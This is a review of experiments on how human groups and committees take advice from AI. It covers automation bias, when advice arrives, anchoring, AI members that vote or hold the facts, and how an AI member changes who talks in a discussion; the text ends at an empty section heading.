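Natali, Marconi and colleagues found in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* that groups were less easily misled than individuals. They gave 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles to 22 students working alone and to a few teams of four. The advice came from what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had written its answers and explanations in advance. It was right on 13 puzzles and wrong on six, with no mistakes in the first nine so that people would come to trust it.

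Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle privately before seeing any advice. People working alone then saw the AI's answer and gave their final one. Teams discussed the puzzle and gave a joint answer. Some teams saw the advice before the discussion and others partway through it. Teams showed significantly less of what the researchers call automation bias, in which people abandon a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Teams and individuals were about equally prone to the opposite error of keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. Team members still reported more trust in AI afterwards than individuals did.

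Teams finished with 75% to 79% of the puzzles right, individuals with 69%, and the AI alone with 68%. But the paper describes only six teams, although its statistics fit seven. Even with seven teams facing six wrong AI answers each, the AI could mislead a team in only 42 decisions, and the measure counts only those in which the team had started out right, so one unusually stubborn team could change the result.

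The measure may also favour teams. An individual's first answer was one person's opinion, while a team's first answer combined four people's, either by weighting their private answers by confidence or by having them agree on one. A team should be less likely to abandon a correct answer that several members support. This is a real benefit of groups, but teams could have it even if each member was as easily swayed as someone working alone.

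In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with automated aids. Crews were as likely as individuals to follow an automated instruction that contradicted their other information. Training about automation bias reduced this error.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once.

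| | Minson and Mueller | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Another person or pair | Statistical program | Simulated chatbot |
| Answer before the advice | Joint estimate | None | Private answers |
| Task | Estimating quantities | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| Can members prove the answer? | Rarely | No | Often |
| Use of advice by groups, compared with individuals | Less | More | Less often misled |

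The timing of the advice could explain all three results, since only Chiang's groups had to start from the adviser's answer. In a 2011 online discussion of Minson and Mueller's *The cost of collaboration*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that pairs might give advice more weight if they received it before talking. Minson agreed that the result would change and would probably look like anchoring. The business school INSEAD also reports that teams making predictions adopted an algorithm's advice more readily when they received it early.

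Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the individuals in Chiang's study also saw the AI's answer first. An early answer would make groups follow the AI more than individuals do only if discussion increased the answer's influence. That is plausible when the AI's message opens the chat and is later used to break ties, but discussion could also reduce its influence by exposing people to other views. An experiment could test this explanation by giving advice to both individuals and groups, early for some and late for others.

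Whether members can prove an answer probably also matters. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but nobody can prove that a particular defendant will stay out of trouble. People in Chiang's pilot were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This would explain why Natali's teams resisted wrong advice and Chiang's groups didn't. It doesn't explain why Minson and Mueller's pairs discounted advice on quantities they couldn't prove either. One difference is that people who disagree about a number can settle on one in between, while a yes-or-no prediction allows no compromise, which makes an outside tiebreaker more useful.

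The quality of the AI explains less of the difference in deference between the studies. COMPAS was about nine points more accurate than the people in the pilot, and the simulated chatbot was at least ten points more accurate than the teams' first answers. If a good first impression made groups defer, Natali's teams, who saw the chatbot give nine correct answers in a row, should have deferred more than Chiang's participants, who saw COMPAS get three of eight practice cases wrong.

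People also weigh advice differently depending on whether they think it came from a person or a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People who have not seen such mistakes often prefer the algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The preference faded when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

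Newer work also finds no general dislike of machines. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people judging answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans. But it matters which humans the AI is compared with. A Fraunhofer AISEC summary, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, reports that students relied on ChatGPT more than on fellow students to spot machine-written text in news articles, but in 2025 relied on language experts more than on ChatGPT.

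These studies, which all tested individuals, show that people can give a machine's advice more weight than a person's. This might help explain why Chiang's groups were more receptive to advice than Minson and Mueller's pairs. But a preference for machines would make individuals rely more on the advice too. It could reverse the comparison between groups and individuals only if it were stronger in groups, which none of these experiments tested. The preference also can't explain why Chiang's result differed from Natali's, since both advisers were machines.

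### Groups advised by language models

No large study seems to have repeated Chiang's comparison of groups with individuals using a current language model. The same team's later experiment with a devil's advocate compared groups only with other groups. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, has the nearest design. It randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* summarizes the experiment and adds that AI-generated text often made up more than 75% of a proposal, though people may have questioned and revised it first. A product proposal has no single right answer, so these results can't show whether pairs accepted more bad advice than individuals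 did.

Individuals now follow chatbots so readily that a comparison between groups and individuals could come out differently. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People could consult a chatbot that researchers had set up to answer some puzzles incorrectly. Those who consulted it followed correct answers over 90% of the time and wrong ones about 80% of the time. Chiang's individuals followed wrong predictions 53% of the time, but they always saw the AI's answer, whereas people who choose to consult a chatbot may already be inclined to accept what it tells them. If individuals accept four wrong answers in five, a group can't do much worse, and a single member who has solved the puzzle could improve its decisions considerably.

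## Experiments on whether the AI speaks first or last

In Rafiee Rad and colleagues' simulations, speaking first gave a member more influence than having the highest weight did. A committee with an AI adviser also has to choose whether to see the AI's answer before discussing a case or only after reaching its own view. Experiments suggest that real teams use advice more when they get it early, and do better with early advice if it is good.

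### Early and late help for teams

The most direct evidence comes from two laboratory experiments in the INSEAD working paper *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*. In the first, the researchers gave teams a prediction task and varied whether and when they received an algorithm's advice. Teams that received it earlier adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcomes. The second experiment also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made teams perform worse, because they relied on it more and had done less reasoning themselves.

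The INSEAD researchers argue that late advice also helps a team build lasting expertise. This is plausible because a team that has never worked out which predictors matter will struggle if the algorithm fails. But better reasoning during an experiment is only indirect evidence of lasting expertise.

An AI can also contribute facts without recommending anything. Yan and Gurkan (2023), in *It depends on the timing*, asked 47 teams of four to rank five new energy drinks by likely profit over a video call. The task was a hidden profile in which each member received 14 of the 25 facts. A chatbot, which the researchers secretly operated by hand, posted three critical facts at two-minute intervals, starting either at the beginning of the 15-minute discussion or halfway through. On a scale from 0 to 12, teams that got the facts early averaged 8.24, and teams that got them late averaged 6.54. The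 paper reports an F statistic of 38 for this difference, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 5, with a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, which is weaker evidence than the reported figure suggests.

Yan and Gurkan think the early chatbot encouraged members to share facts of their own. In the first half of the discussion, teams with the early chatbot scored higher on a software measure of analytical language (30.3 against 22.6, out of 99). Members who got the facts early also rated their teammates' information as more valuable. But having more time to use the facts could explain the better decisions just as well. The early teams had all three facts with 11 minutes left, while the late teams got the last one with three and a half minutes left. The experiment also had no teams without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the late facts helped at all.

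Teams that received help early talked more analytically in this experiment but reasoned together less in INSEAD's. One possible reason is that a new fact prompts more discussion than a recommendation, which a team can simply agree with.

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 three-person student teams to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Teams spent 15 minutes generating ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing them, and 10 minutes on a final review. Early teams had a language model only for the first 15 minutes, and late teams only for the second 15. Other teams had it throughout or not at all. Experts, scoring mainly on seven-point scales, gave the early teams 4.88 on average, the late teams 4.52 and the teams without AI 4.39. The difference between the late teams and those without AI was not statistically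 significant. Teams that had the model throughout did as well as the early teams.

The late teams sent the AI about as many queries as the early teams did. Only 11% of the ideas the late teams had written down before the selection stage reached their submissions, compared with 32% for teams without AI. Each AI reply was visible only to the member who asked for it, and 9.6% of the late teams' AI material entered the submission without appearing in the team chat, compared with 3.9% for early teams.

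Early access gave teams about 20 written ideas to choose from instead of four, but it also reduced the number that members came up with themselves from 3.9 to 1.3. The researchers instructed the model to generate ideas in the first stage and refine them in the second, so the early and late teams differed in the model's task as well as its timing. The results favour bringing in an AI early when it supplies options. They are weaker evidence about when a committee should see a recommendation, which offers one answer instead of many.

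### The same puzzles in two orders

In their experiment with logic puzzles, Natali and colleagues varied when teams saw a simulated chatbot's answer. Teams had three minutes per puzzle, and members spent the first minute answering privately. Group-first teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a joint answer. They then saw the chatbot's answer and had one more minute to settle on a final answer. AI-first teams saw the chatbot's answer right after the private step and discussed it for two minutes.

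| Share of puzzles right | Group-first teams | AI-first teams |
|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined by confidence | 50% | 58% |
| Joint answer before advice | 58% | Not collected |
| Final answer | 75% | 79% |

The AI-first teams finished four points ahead, but they had started eight points ahead, so the group-first teams improved more. The paper's statistics imply that there were only three AI-first teams and four group-first teams. Three more correct answers out of 76 from the group-first teams would have closed the final gap.

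The clearer difference is that group-first teams were more likely to keep their own answer over the chatbot's, whether theirs was right and the chatbot's wrong or the other way round. Natali and colleagues suspect that these teams had become entrenched after agreeing among themselves. They also had half as long as the AI-first teams to consider the advice, which could have had the same effect. And they had agreed on their starting answer aloud, whereas the AI-first teams' starting answers were private.

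When the group talks first, researchers can measure the effect of discussion separately from the effect of the chatbot's advice. In teams that used this order, discussion reduced errors from 38 to 32, and the final minute with the chatbot reduced them to 19.

### Is following the AI a bias?

Researchers often treat following an AI's wrong answer as evidence of anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that following the AI can be sensible even when its answer is wrong. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this claim. In the main task, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with more time to decide followed fewer of the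 reversed predictions, which Rastogi's team interpreted as a reduction in anchoring.

A simple calculation supports Collins. Suppose a worker is right 65% of the time alone, and the worker's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 85% of the time, it will be right in 75% of their disagreements, so the worker should follow it. If the AI's accuracy is only 58%, that share falls to 43%, and the worker should keep their own answer. Rastogi's workers had good reason to believe the higher figure, so following the AI was reasonable given what they knew, even though it made them less accurate on the reversed cases.

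Collins also notes that in a second experiment by the same team, conditions that led workers to follow fewer wrong predictions also led them to follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He argues that people give a good algorithm too little weight in most prediction tasks.

This objection also applies to some of the team experiments. Natali's chatbot was right on the first nine puzzles, so a team that trusted it on the tenth was not obviously biased. INSEAD's finding that early advice from a poor algorithm did harm would show anchoring only if the teams knew, or could have worked out, that the algorithm was poor. Anchoring may still be present, but Collins's argument shows that researchers can't detect it just by counting how often people follow planted errors.

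In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct first estimate for an incorrect one from the AI. The experts' final estimates reflected the AI's figure almost as much as their own earlier one, and the AI's influence grew when they had to work quickly.

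Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but their paper also says that moving halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice would generally be rational. The experts also made no second estimate without the AI. If they had, some of their estimates would probably have moved toward the AI's wherever it was right. Relying on the AI more under time pressure may also be sensible, because a rushed expert's own judgment is less reliable. It was still risky, because experts who abandoned correct estimates under time pressure moved further from the truth, though time pressure didn't make them do so more often.

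### Separating anchoring from sensible updating

One way to isolate anchoring is to give people advice they know is worthless. A sensible person would give it no weight, so any movement toward it is anchoring. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that did this. People moved toward advice they had been told was useless, even after the analysis allowed for any deliberate use of it. This effect was equally strong whatever the quality of the advice.

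That last result suggests a way to measure anchoring in groups. Researchers could tell different groups, truthfully, that their adviser is useless, moderately accurate or very accurate. If groups moved 10% of the way toward useless advice and 45% of the way toward very accurate advice, the first 10 points would be anchoring and the other 35 would be a response to the adviser's accuracy. That response could still be too large or too small, so the researchers would also need to calculate how far a group should move.

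An AI can also protect people from an anchor. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, tested this with 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants saw either 100 or 50,000, with a note that the number was random, and then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. Without AI, the median estimate was 24,000 higher among people who saw the larger number. Among people who had to consult a language model before answering, the difference was 2,000. The model could probably give them the true figure, about 9,900.

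If people update their beliefs correctly, they should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, a property that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls path independence. An experimenter could test this by giving every team the same facts, the same AI advice and equal time to consider the advice, and varying only whether the facts or the advice came first. If the AI-first teams ended up closer to the AI's answer, order must have biased at least one set of teams. The result wouldn't show which, because the AI-first teams might have anchored on the AI's answer, or the other teams on their own first answer.

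To judge whether a group changed its answer too much or too little after hearing from an AI, researchers need to know how much it should have changed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes close to this with individuals. Participants looked at a photograph and stated how likely the person was to be over 21, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The researchers compared several mathematical models of belief updating to see which best predicted the revised answers. A team version would also need to account for any overlap between the members' evidence and the AI's.

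An experiment on speaking order would also need some teams that record nothing beforehand, because writing down an answer changes how people treat advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who made their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it, because they adjusted away from it. This is the opposite of simple anchoring, and a researcher who studied only people with recorded first estimates would miss it.

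### Recording judgments first

The evidence for recording judgments first is strongest for people working alone. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud as they made diagnoses. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it with the patient's information, and then those without AI. Physicians who diagnosed first also examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Rader found a similar benefit with human advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, participants who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, though receiving advice in either order was better than receiving none.

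People who commit to a judgment first may also undervalue the advice they see later. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Participants were more accurate when they held back their own judgment, because they overweighted their own opinion less. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people watched videos of game-show contestants and predicted whether they would cooperate or betray each other. They relied on an algorithm's warnings significantly more when they saw the warnings before the video than after it.

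Late advice helped Yin's physicians, while INSEAD's teams did better with early advice. This may be because a physician can change a provisional diagnosis alone, but a team that has already agreed needs someone to suggest reopening the question.

A committee could avoid this problem by having members record their judgments privately and then showing them the AI's answer before they discuss the case. Natali's AI-first teams followed this procedure. Members had an independent judgment to compare with the advice, but the team had not yet reached a decision. Three teams are too few to establish that this works best, but it gives the advice more chance to influence the decision than waiting until the group has decided, as one hospital tumour board did.

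Making advice optional would protect independence too, but people may then not benefit from it. In another of BIT's scenarios, a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. Without AI, the share of people who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher if the club had paid a large fee instead of a small deposit. Among people who had to consult the AI, the difference was 16 points. Neither AI on request nor an AI that only prompted people to reflect reduced the difference significantly. Required advice also made people more susceptible to a decoy in a choice between magazine subscriptions. These comparisons are shaky because 94% of people without AI finished the survey, but only 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those with the reflective version did.

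In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose keeping people's judgments independent throughout. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They simulated this procedure with existing data from ten sets of tasks, including medical diagnosis and spotting fake videos. In the simulations, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice.

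People who had already formed a judgment usually kept it. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and correctly kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the tiebreakers did better overall.

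On average, the AI disagreed with the first person in 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. At the rates above, people revising their own answers would get about 17 or 18 of these 34 cases right, while tiebreakers would get about 21 right, as many as if they always sided with the AI. On average, then, the tiebreakers recovered the accuracy that people lost by ignoring the AI but added little of their own, although the procedure did beat the AI in some datasets. The procedure also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

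If those rates held elsewhere, letting people revise their own answers would be more accurate than a tiebreaker only when the AI was right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements. Judging separately has a further drawback for a committee, because its members can't pool the facts each of them holds.

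## Experiments with an AI as a voting or informed member

An AI member, unlike an adviser, can defend its answer, supply facts that nobody else has and, if the group allows it, vote. One of the two main experiments on AI members gave the AI a vote equal to everyone else's. The other gave it no vote but varied how much information it had.

### An AI with an equal vote

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, formed ten committees, each with two English teachers from China and an AI, to rank three essays by American seventh-graders. All three members first ranked the essays alone. They presented their rankings in random order over a video call and discussed them for up to 15 minutes. Each member, including the AI, then voted separately, and the majority decided each place in the ranking.

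The AI, AESER, scored essays with a neural network. Its scores agreed well with those of human markers (0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It could not follow a live conversation, so a researcher secretly operated its side of the discussion. He listened to the teachers, worked out what kind of question they were asking and picked a matching template, which the software filled with sentences from the essays. After about five seconds of silence, he could also have AESER ask a teacher about a point on which their scores differed.

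Nine of the ten committees ended on the ranking that the AI had first proposed. However, the reported figures imply that in eight of the ten, at least one teacher had privately chosen the same ranking, so that ranking already had at least two of the three votes. At most two of the nine committees therefore needed any persuading. In the tenth, the teachers suggested that the AI change its ranking, and it did.

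The better evidence of influence comes from seven committees in which one teacher's initial ranking matched the AI's and the other's did not. All seven dissenters moved toward the AI's ranking, and five adopted it completely. They often said that their colleague, not the AI, had persuaded them. But one teacher still disagreed after hearing her colleague, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI had reached the same ranking as her colleague. The AI may have acted as a second opponent, and adding a second opponent made a clear difference in Asch's experiments. Half of the teachers said that the AI's training on about a thousand essays made it more credible.

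Zheng and colleagues did not include any committees without an AI, so nobody knows how many dissenters would have changed their positions anyway. The AI's ranking may also have been good, in which case the teachers who shared it had the better arguments.

### Why the AI stayed secondary

The teachers valued AESER, and only one of the 20 thought the decision would have been better without it. But they talked mainly to each other and felt less heard by the AI than by their colleague, and 11 said they would prefer AESER as an assistant.

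Most of the teachers' complaints were about the conversation with AESER. Two teachers who disagreed about whether an essay was off topic asked it about the content to settle the matter, but it could only list key sentences. AESER generated its questions from differences in scores, so they often had little to do with the teachers' discussion. It would change its ranking only if its confidence about two essays had been low from the start and both teachers agreed to the change, so a good argument against a confident score had no effect.

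AESER's model took the whole essay into account, but the explanations for its scores quoted single sentences, so some teachers concluded that it judged essays one sentence at a time. Seven teachers doubted that a machine could judge content or style at all.

The study predates current language models, which can hold this kind of conversation, so it is poor evidence that a voting AI would still play a secondary role today. The teachers' views on whether the AI should vote may be less outdated. Eight supported an equal vote, five strongly opposed it, and others wanted the AI's vote to count for less or wanted the AI to earn their trust first. Three of the opponents thought AI could not match a teacher's ability. A fourth worried about losing control of her own teaching if an AI graded her students differently. The fifth argued that people in awe of data would already follow the AI, so giving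 it a vote as well would make it more powerful than the humans.

### An AI that knows everyone's facts

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, varied the AI's knowledge. They gave 215 students in 81 teams a hidden profile about hiring an airline pilot. Each of the four candidates had ten traits, and the best candidate, Gamma, had the most strengths. Each person spent ten minutes memorising six traits per candidate, four of which the whole team received. The researchers divided the traits so that Gamma looked worse than the others to each person, but two people could have identified Gamma as the best by pooling everything they had read.

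| Facts available | Gamma | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses |
| Two people's | 5 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 4 weaknesses |
| All | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. The remaining teams had two people and a version of Alex that had only the facts a third person would have had and recommended one of the weaker candidates. Alex ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and teams typed questions to it on a laptop. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but did not reveal how much information it had.

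| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28.0% (7 of 25) | 67.9% (19 of 28) | 28.6% (8 of 28) |
| Share of privately held facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Teams without an AI did barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The fully informed AI more than doubled that rate, and it helped even when no one initially favoured Gamma.

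The facts Alex gave may have helped teams, as well as its recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list everything it knew, 18 chose Gamma, compared with one of the other six. But the teams decided what to ask, and more careful teams may have both asked for the facts and chosen better.

The experiment probably overstates how much such an AI would help a working committee. When tested before the discussion, people recalled only about two and a half of the six traits they had read for each candidate, and they had no files to check. Alex therefore helped partly by supplying traits that people had forgotten, which a committee with the files would need less. Few real AIs would have all the information that each member holds privately, and if one did, the committee would have little to add. Alex's recommendation was right every time, but nine of the 28 teams that could have followed it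 chose someone else.

### A partly informed AI

Teams with the partly informed AI did no better than all-human teams. Zercher and colleagues treat this as a failure to benefit from AI, but these teams did about as well with Alex in place of a third person, holding the same facts that person would have had. With fewer than 30 teams in each condition, though, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

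The teams did not treat this AI as having all the information. Per person, they questioned its answers more than twice as often as teams with the fully informed AI, and asked for its recommendation almost three times as often. They discussed at length the facts that only it had, but then rejected its recommendation more often than not.

They were right to reject Alex's recommendation, which was always wrong. But the facts behind it were accurate, and those that only Alex held supported Gamma. Like each human member, Alex could have every fact right and still favour the wrong candidate. The teams needed to use Alex's facts without following its recommendation, but 86% of teams chose a candidate whom at least one of the two people had preferred from the start.

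The paper's test statistics show that the AI did little to change people's minds. They imply that in 11 of the 28 teams, at least one person initially preferred Gamma. Eight of those 11 teams chose Gamma, and none of the other 17 did. Among the all-human teams, six of the 11 in which someone initially preferred Gamma chose it, as did one of the other 14. A person who favoured Gamma may have had an easier time in the teams with the partly informed AI because they had only one colleague to persuade.

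Sharing more facts was evidently not enough to improve decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), a study of 281 groups, also found that an AI facilitator increased information sharing without significantly changing decisions. In *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), groups of three people worked on a hidden profile in a chat with an AI. When the AI only asked for facts that members had not shared, members revealed more but decided less accurately than groups whose AI did not intervene. Hsu attributes this to mental overload, because nobody was putting the facts together. The loss of accuracy was smaller when the AI also summarised the discussion.

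Zercher and colleagues explain their result by *social validation*, the tendency to trust information that someone else can confirm. When Alex was fully informed, at least one person had read each of its facts, but when it was partly informed, it had eight facts that nobody could confirm. The videos show that unfamiliar facts surprised teams more when they came from Alex than from a colleague. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026), a summary for businesses, makes the stronger claim that trust arose only when people could verify what the AI told them.

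The difference in trust was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The two versions of Alex also gave different recommendations and worked with different numbers of people, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of verification. A better test would give every team the same partly informed AI and tell only some of them which facts it had received.

Alex also created an imbalance between the people. One member sat in front of the laptop and read Alex's answers aloud. In the two-person teams, after Alex joined in, that member mentioned 30% of the candidate facts on average and the other mentioned 20%. A committee chair who is the only person operating the AI could gain a similar advantage, and would also choose which questions to ask it.

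### Who owns the decision

In *Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration*, Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl (2025) had 85 people in 35 teams make a decision with a generative AI to study how ownership of the decision affected team climate, which is roughly how members experience working together. Climate improved when the humans owned the decision. Ownership by the AI had a negative effect that was not statistically significant, but it improved the climate among people who saw the AI as a teammate.

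With only 35 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate harm from AI ownership. The favourable result for people who saw the AI as a teammate is hard to interpret, because a pleasant discussion could have led them both to see it that way and to rate the climate highly. People who see an AI as a teammate may also be uncommon. In the pilot-hiring experiment, participants rated Alex 4.17 out of 5 as a tool and only 2.42 as a team member, though it was introduced as part of the team.

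A good group climate doesn't make a decision accurate. A committee might keep ownership of a decision with its human members because they are accountable for the result or will work harder on it, but those members can feel fully in charge and still be wrong.

### Formal and informal power

A vote gives an AI formal power over a decision. It can also have informal power, by knowing more than the others or by arguing well. A simple calculation supports the teacher who said that adding a vote to the AI's existing influence would give it too much power.

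Suppose a committee of two people and an AI must choose between two answers. Each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three cast sealed votes before anyone speaks, the AI's vote decides the outcome only when the people disagree, which happens in 42% of cases. The committee is right 82.6% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the two people outvote it 49% of the time.

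Now suppose the AI presents its answer first, and each person independently adopts it half the time. The AI still has one vote in three, but when it is wrong, the people now outvote it only 12% of the time. The committee's accuracy falls to just under 81%, barely better than the AI alone. The AI's informal influence over the other two members has removed most of the protection their votes provided.

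An equal vote can also give the AI too little weight. If the members' errors are independent and the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, the committee is most accurate when it follows the AI, even if both people disagree with it. Equal voting then reduces accuracy, so a committee that keeps it must have some other reason, such as accountability.

In Zheng's committees, the AI's vote decided the outcome only twice, both times by breaking a tie. Five of the seven dissenting teachers had adopted the AI's ranking by the final vote, so the two teachers in each of those committees would have reached the same decision without its vote. Alex had no vote, and people regarded it as a tool, but teams that had the fully informed version chose the right candidate more than twice as often as teams without it.

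This comparison suggests that knowledge matters more than a vote, but it can't prove this because Zheng gave every AI a vote, Zercher gave none, and the tasks were different. The effect of fluency is even less clear, because neither experiment gave groups a fluent and a clumsy version of the same AI. Researchers would need to vary the AI's vote, knowledge and fluency independently to separate their effects.

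Denying the AI a vote is therefore a weak safeguard if it speaks before people have recorded their own judgments. But if the pilot-hiring teams had voted before hearing from the AI, they would have voted without facts they badly needed. As a compromise, the AI could list its facts first and give its recommendation only after everyone has voted. The group would then vote again if the recommendation changed anyone's mind. Neither experiment tried this. The AI would also have to list all its facts, because a selective list could steer the group.

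## How an AI member changes what people say to each other

An AI member can change a discussion without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the hiring panel meets in a text chat with an AI as its fourth participant, and the recruiter hardly appears in the log. The recruiter may have had little chance to speak, or may have made points that the manager and the engineer never took up. The recruiter may also have disagreed with the choice of B without saying so. A log records how much people said and whether anyone responded, and researchers have studied both in some detail. They have barely measured disagreement that people kept to themselves, which a log can't record.

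### Who does the talking

*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and an AI with 37 teams of three students. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for surviving a crash landing. The AI ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be friendly and write short replies. It sent an average of 23 messages per session, while each student on its team averaged 17, and its messages were nearly three times as long as theirs. At those rates, it wrote about two thirds of its team's words.

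The researchers scored the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method published in 2019. Software represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, calculates how similar the messages are, and tracks those similarities through the conversation. Each participant gets six scores.

| Score | What it measures | AI | Students with an AI | Students without an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
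| Participation | Share of messages, relative to an equal share | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Internal cohesion | Similarity to one's own earlier messages | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Responsivity | Similarity to teammates' earlier messages | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | Similarity of teammates' later messages to one's own | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Newness | New information, as opposed to repetition | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
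| Communication density | How concisely one conveys information | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The AI talked more than the students in its group, repeated itself more and added less new information. It also took over the planning. Choi and colleagues read the chats and found that the AI often proposed how to sort the items, set the priorities and kept asking for agreement, while the students gave short, approving replies. Students also gave it clerical tasks, such as repeating the list or putting the items in order.

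The researchers conclude that students reasoned less and deferred more to the AI. But asking the AI to keep the list isn't deference. Some students did ask it whether an item mattered, which comes closer to deference if they then accepted its answer. However, the students didn't rank the items themselves before the chat, so it's unclear whether they gave up their own views or hadn't formed any yet.

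The same laboratory, at the University of California, Irvine, then studied a moral decision in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). Nia Nixon and colleagues had students decide, in an 18-minute chat, whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit. Midway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. The AI ran on a small Google model and played a peer called Clever Lamarr.

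According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI had the highest participation score in all 16 teams that included it. It was less concise than the students and added less new information. Individual students participated less than those in the all-human teams, which SmarterArticles takes as a sign that the AI crowded them out.

That last result is partly arithmetic, because participation is measured as a share. If the AI sends more than a third of a team's messages, the two students must average less than a third each, even if they write as much as they would have without it. The number of messages is a better measure of whether people say less. In the 2025 experiment, students with an AI sent 17 messages each and students without one sent 22, but this difference was not statistically significant.

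Other evidence on the amount of talk is mixed. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that teams with an AI talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams. As the task got harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more and the teams with an AI talked less. But these teams were operating controls together rather than settling a question, and talking less may not hurt a team that needs fewer words to coordinate. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks gave a chatbot to seven groups of four for a brainstorming and evaluation task. Some members left the work to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas.

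Both Irvine experiments show that an AI member can take the largest share of a conversation. There is weaker evidence that people then say less than they otherwise would.

### Whether people respond to each other

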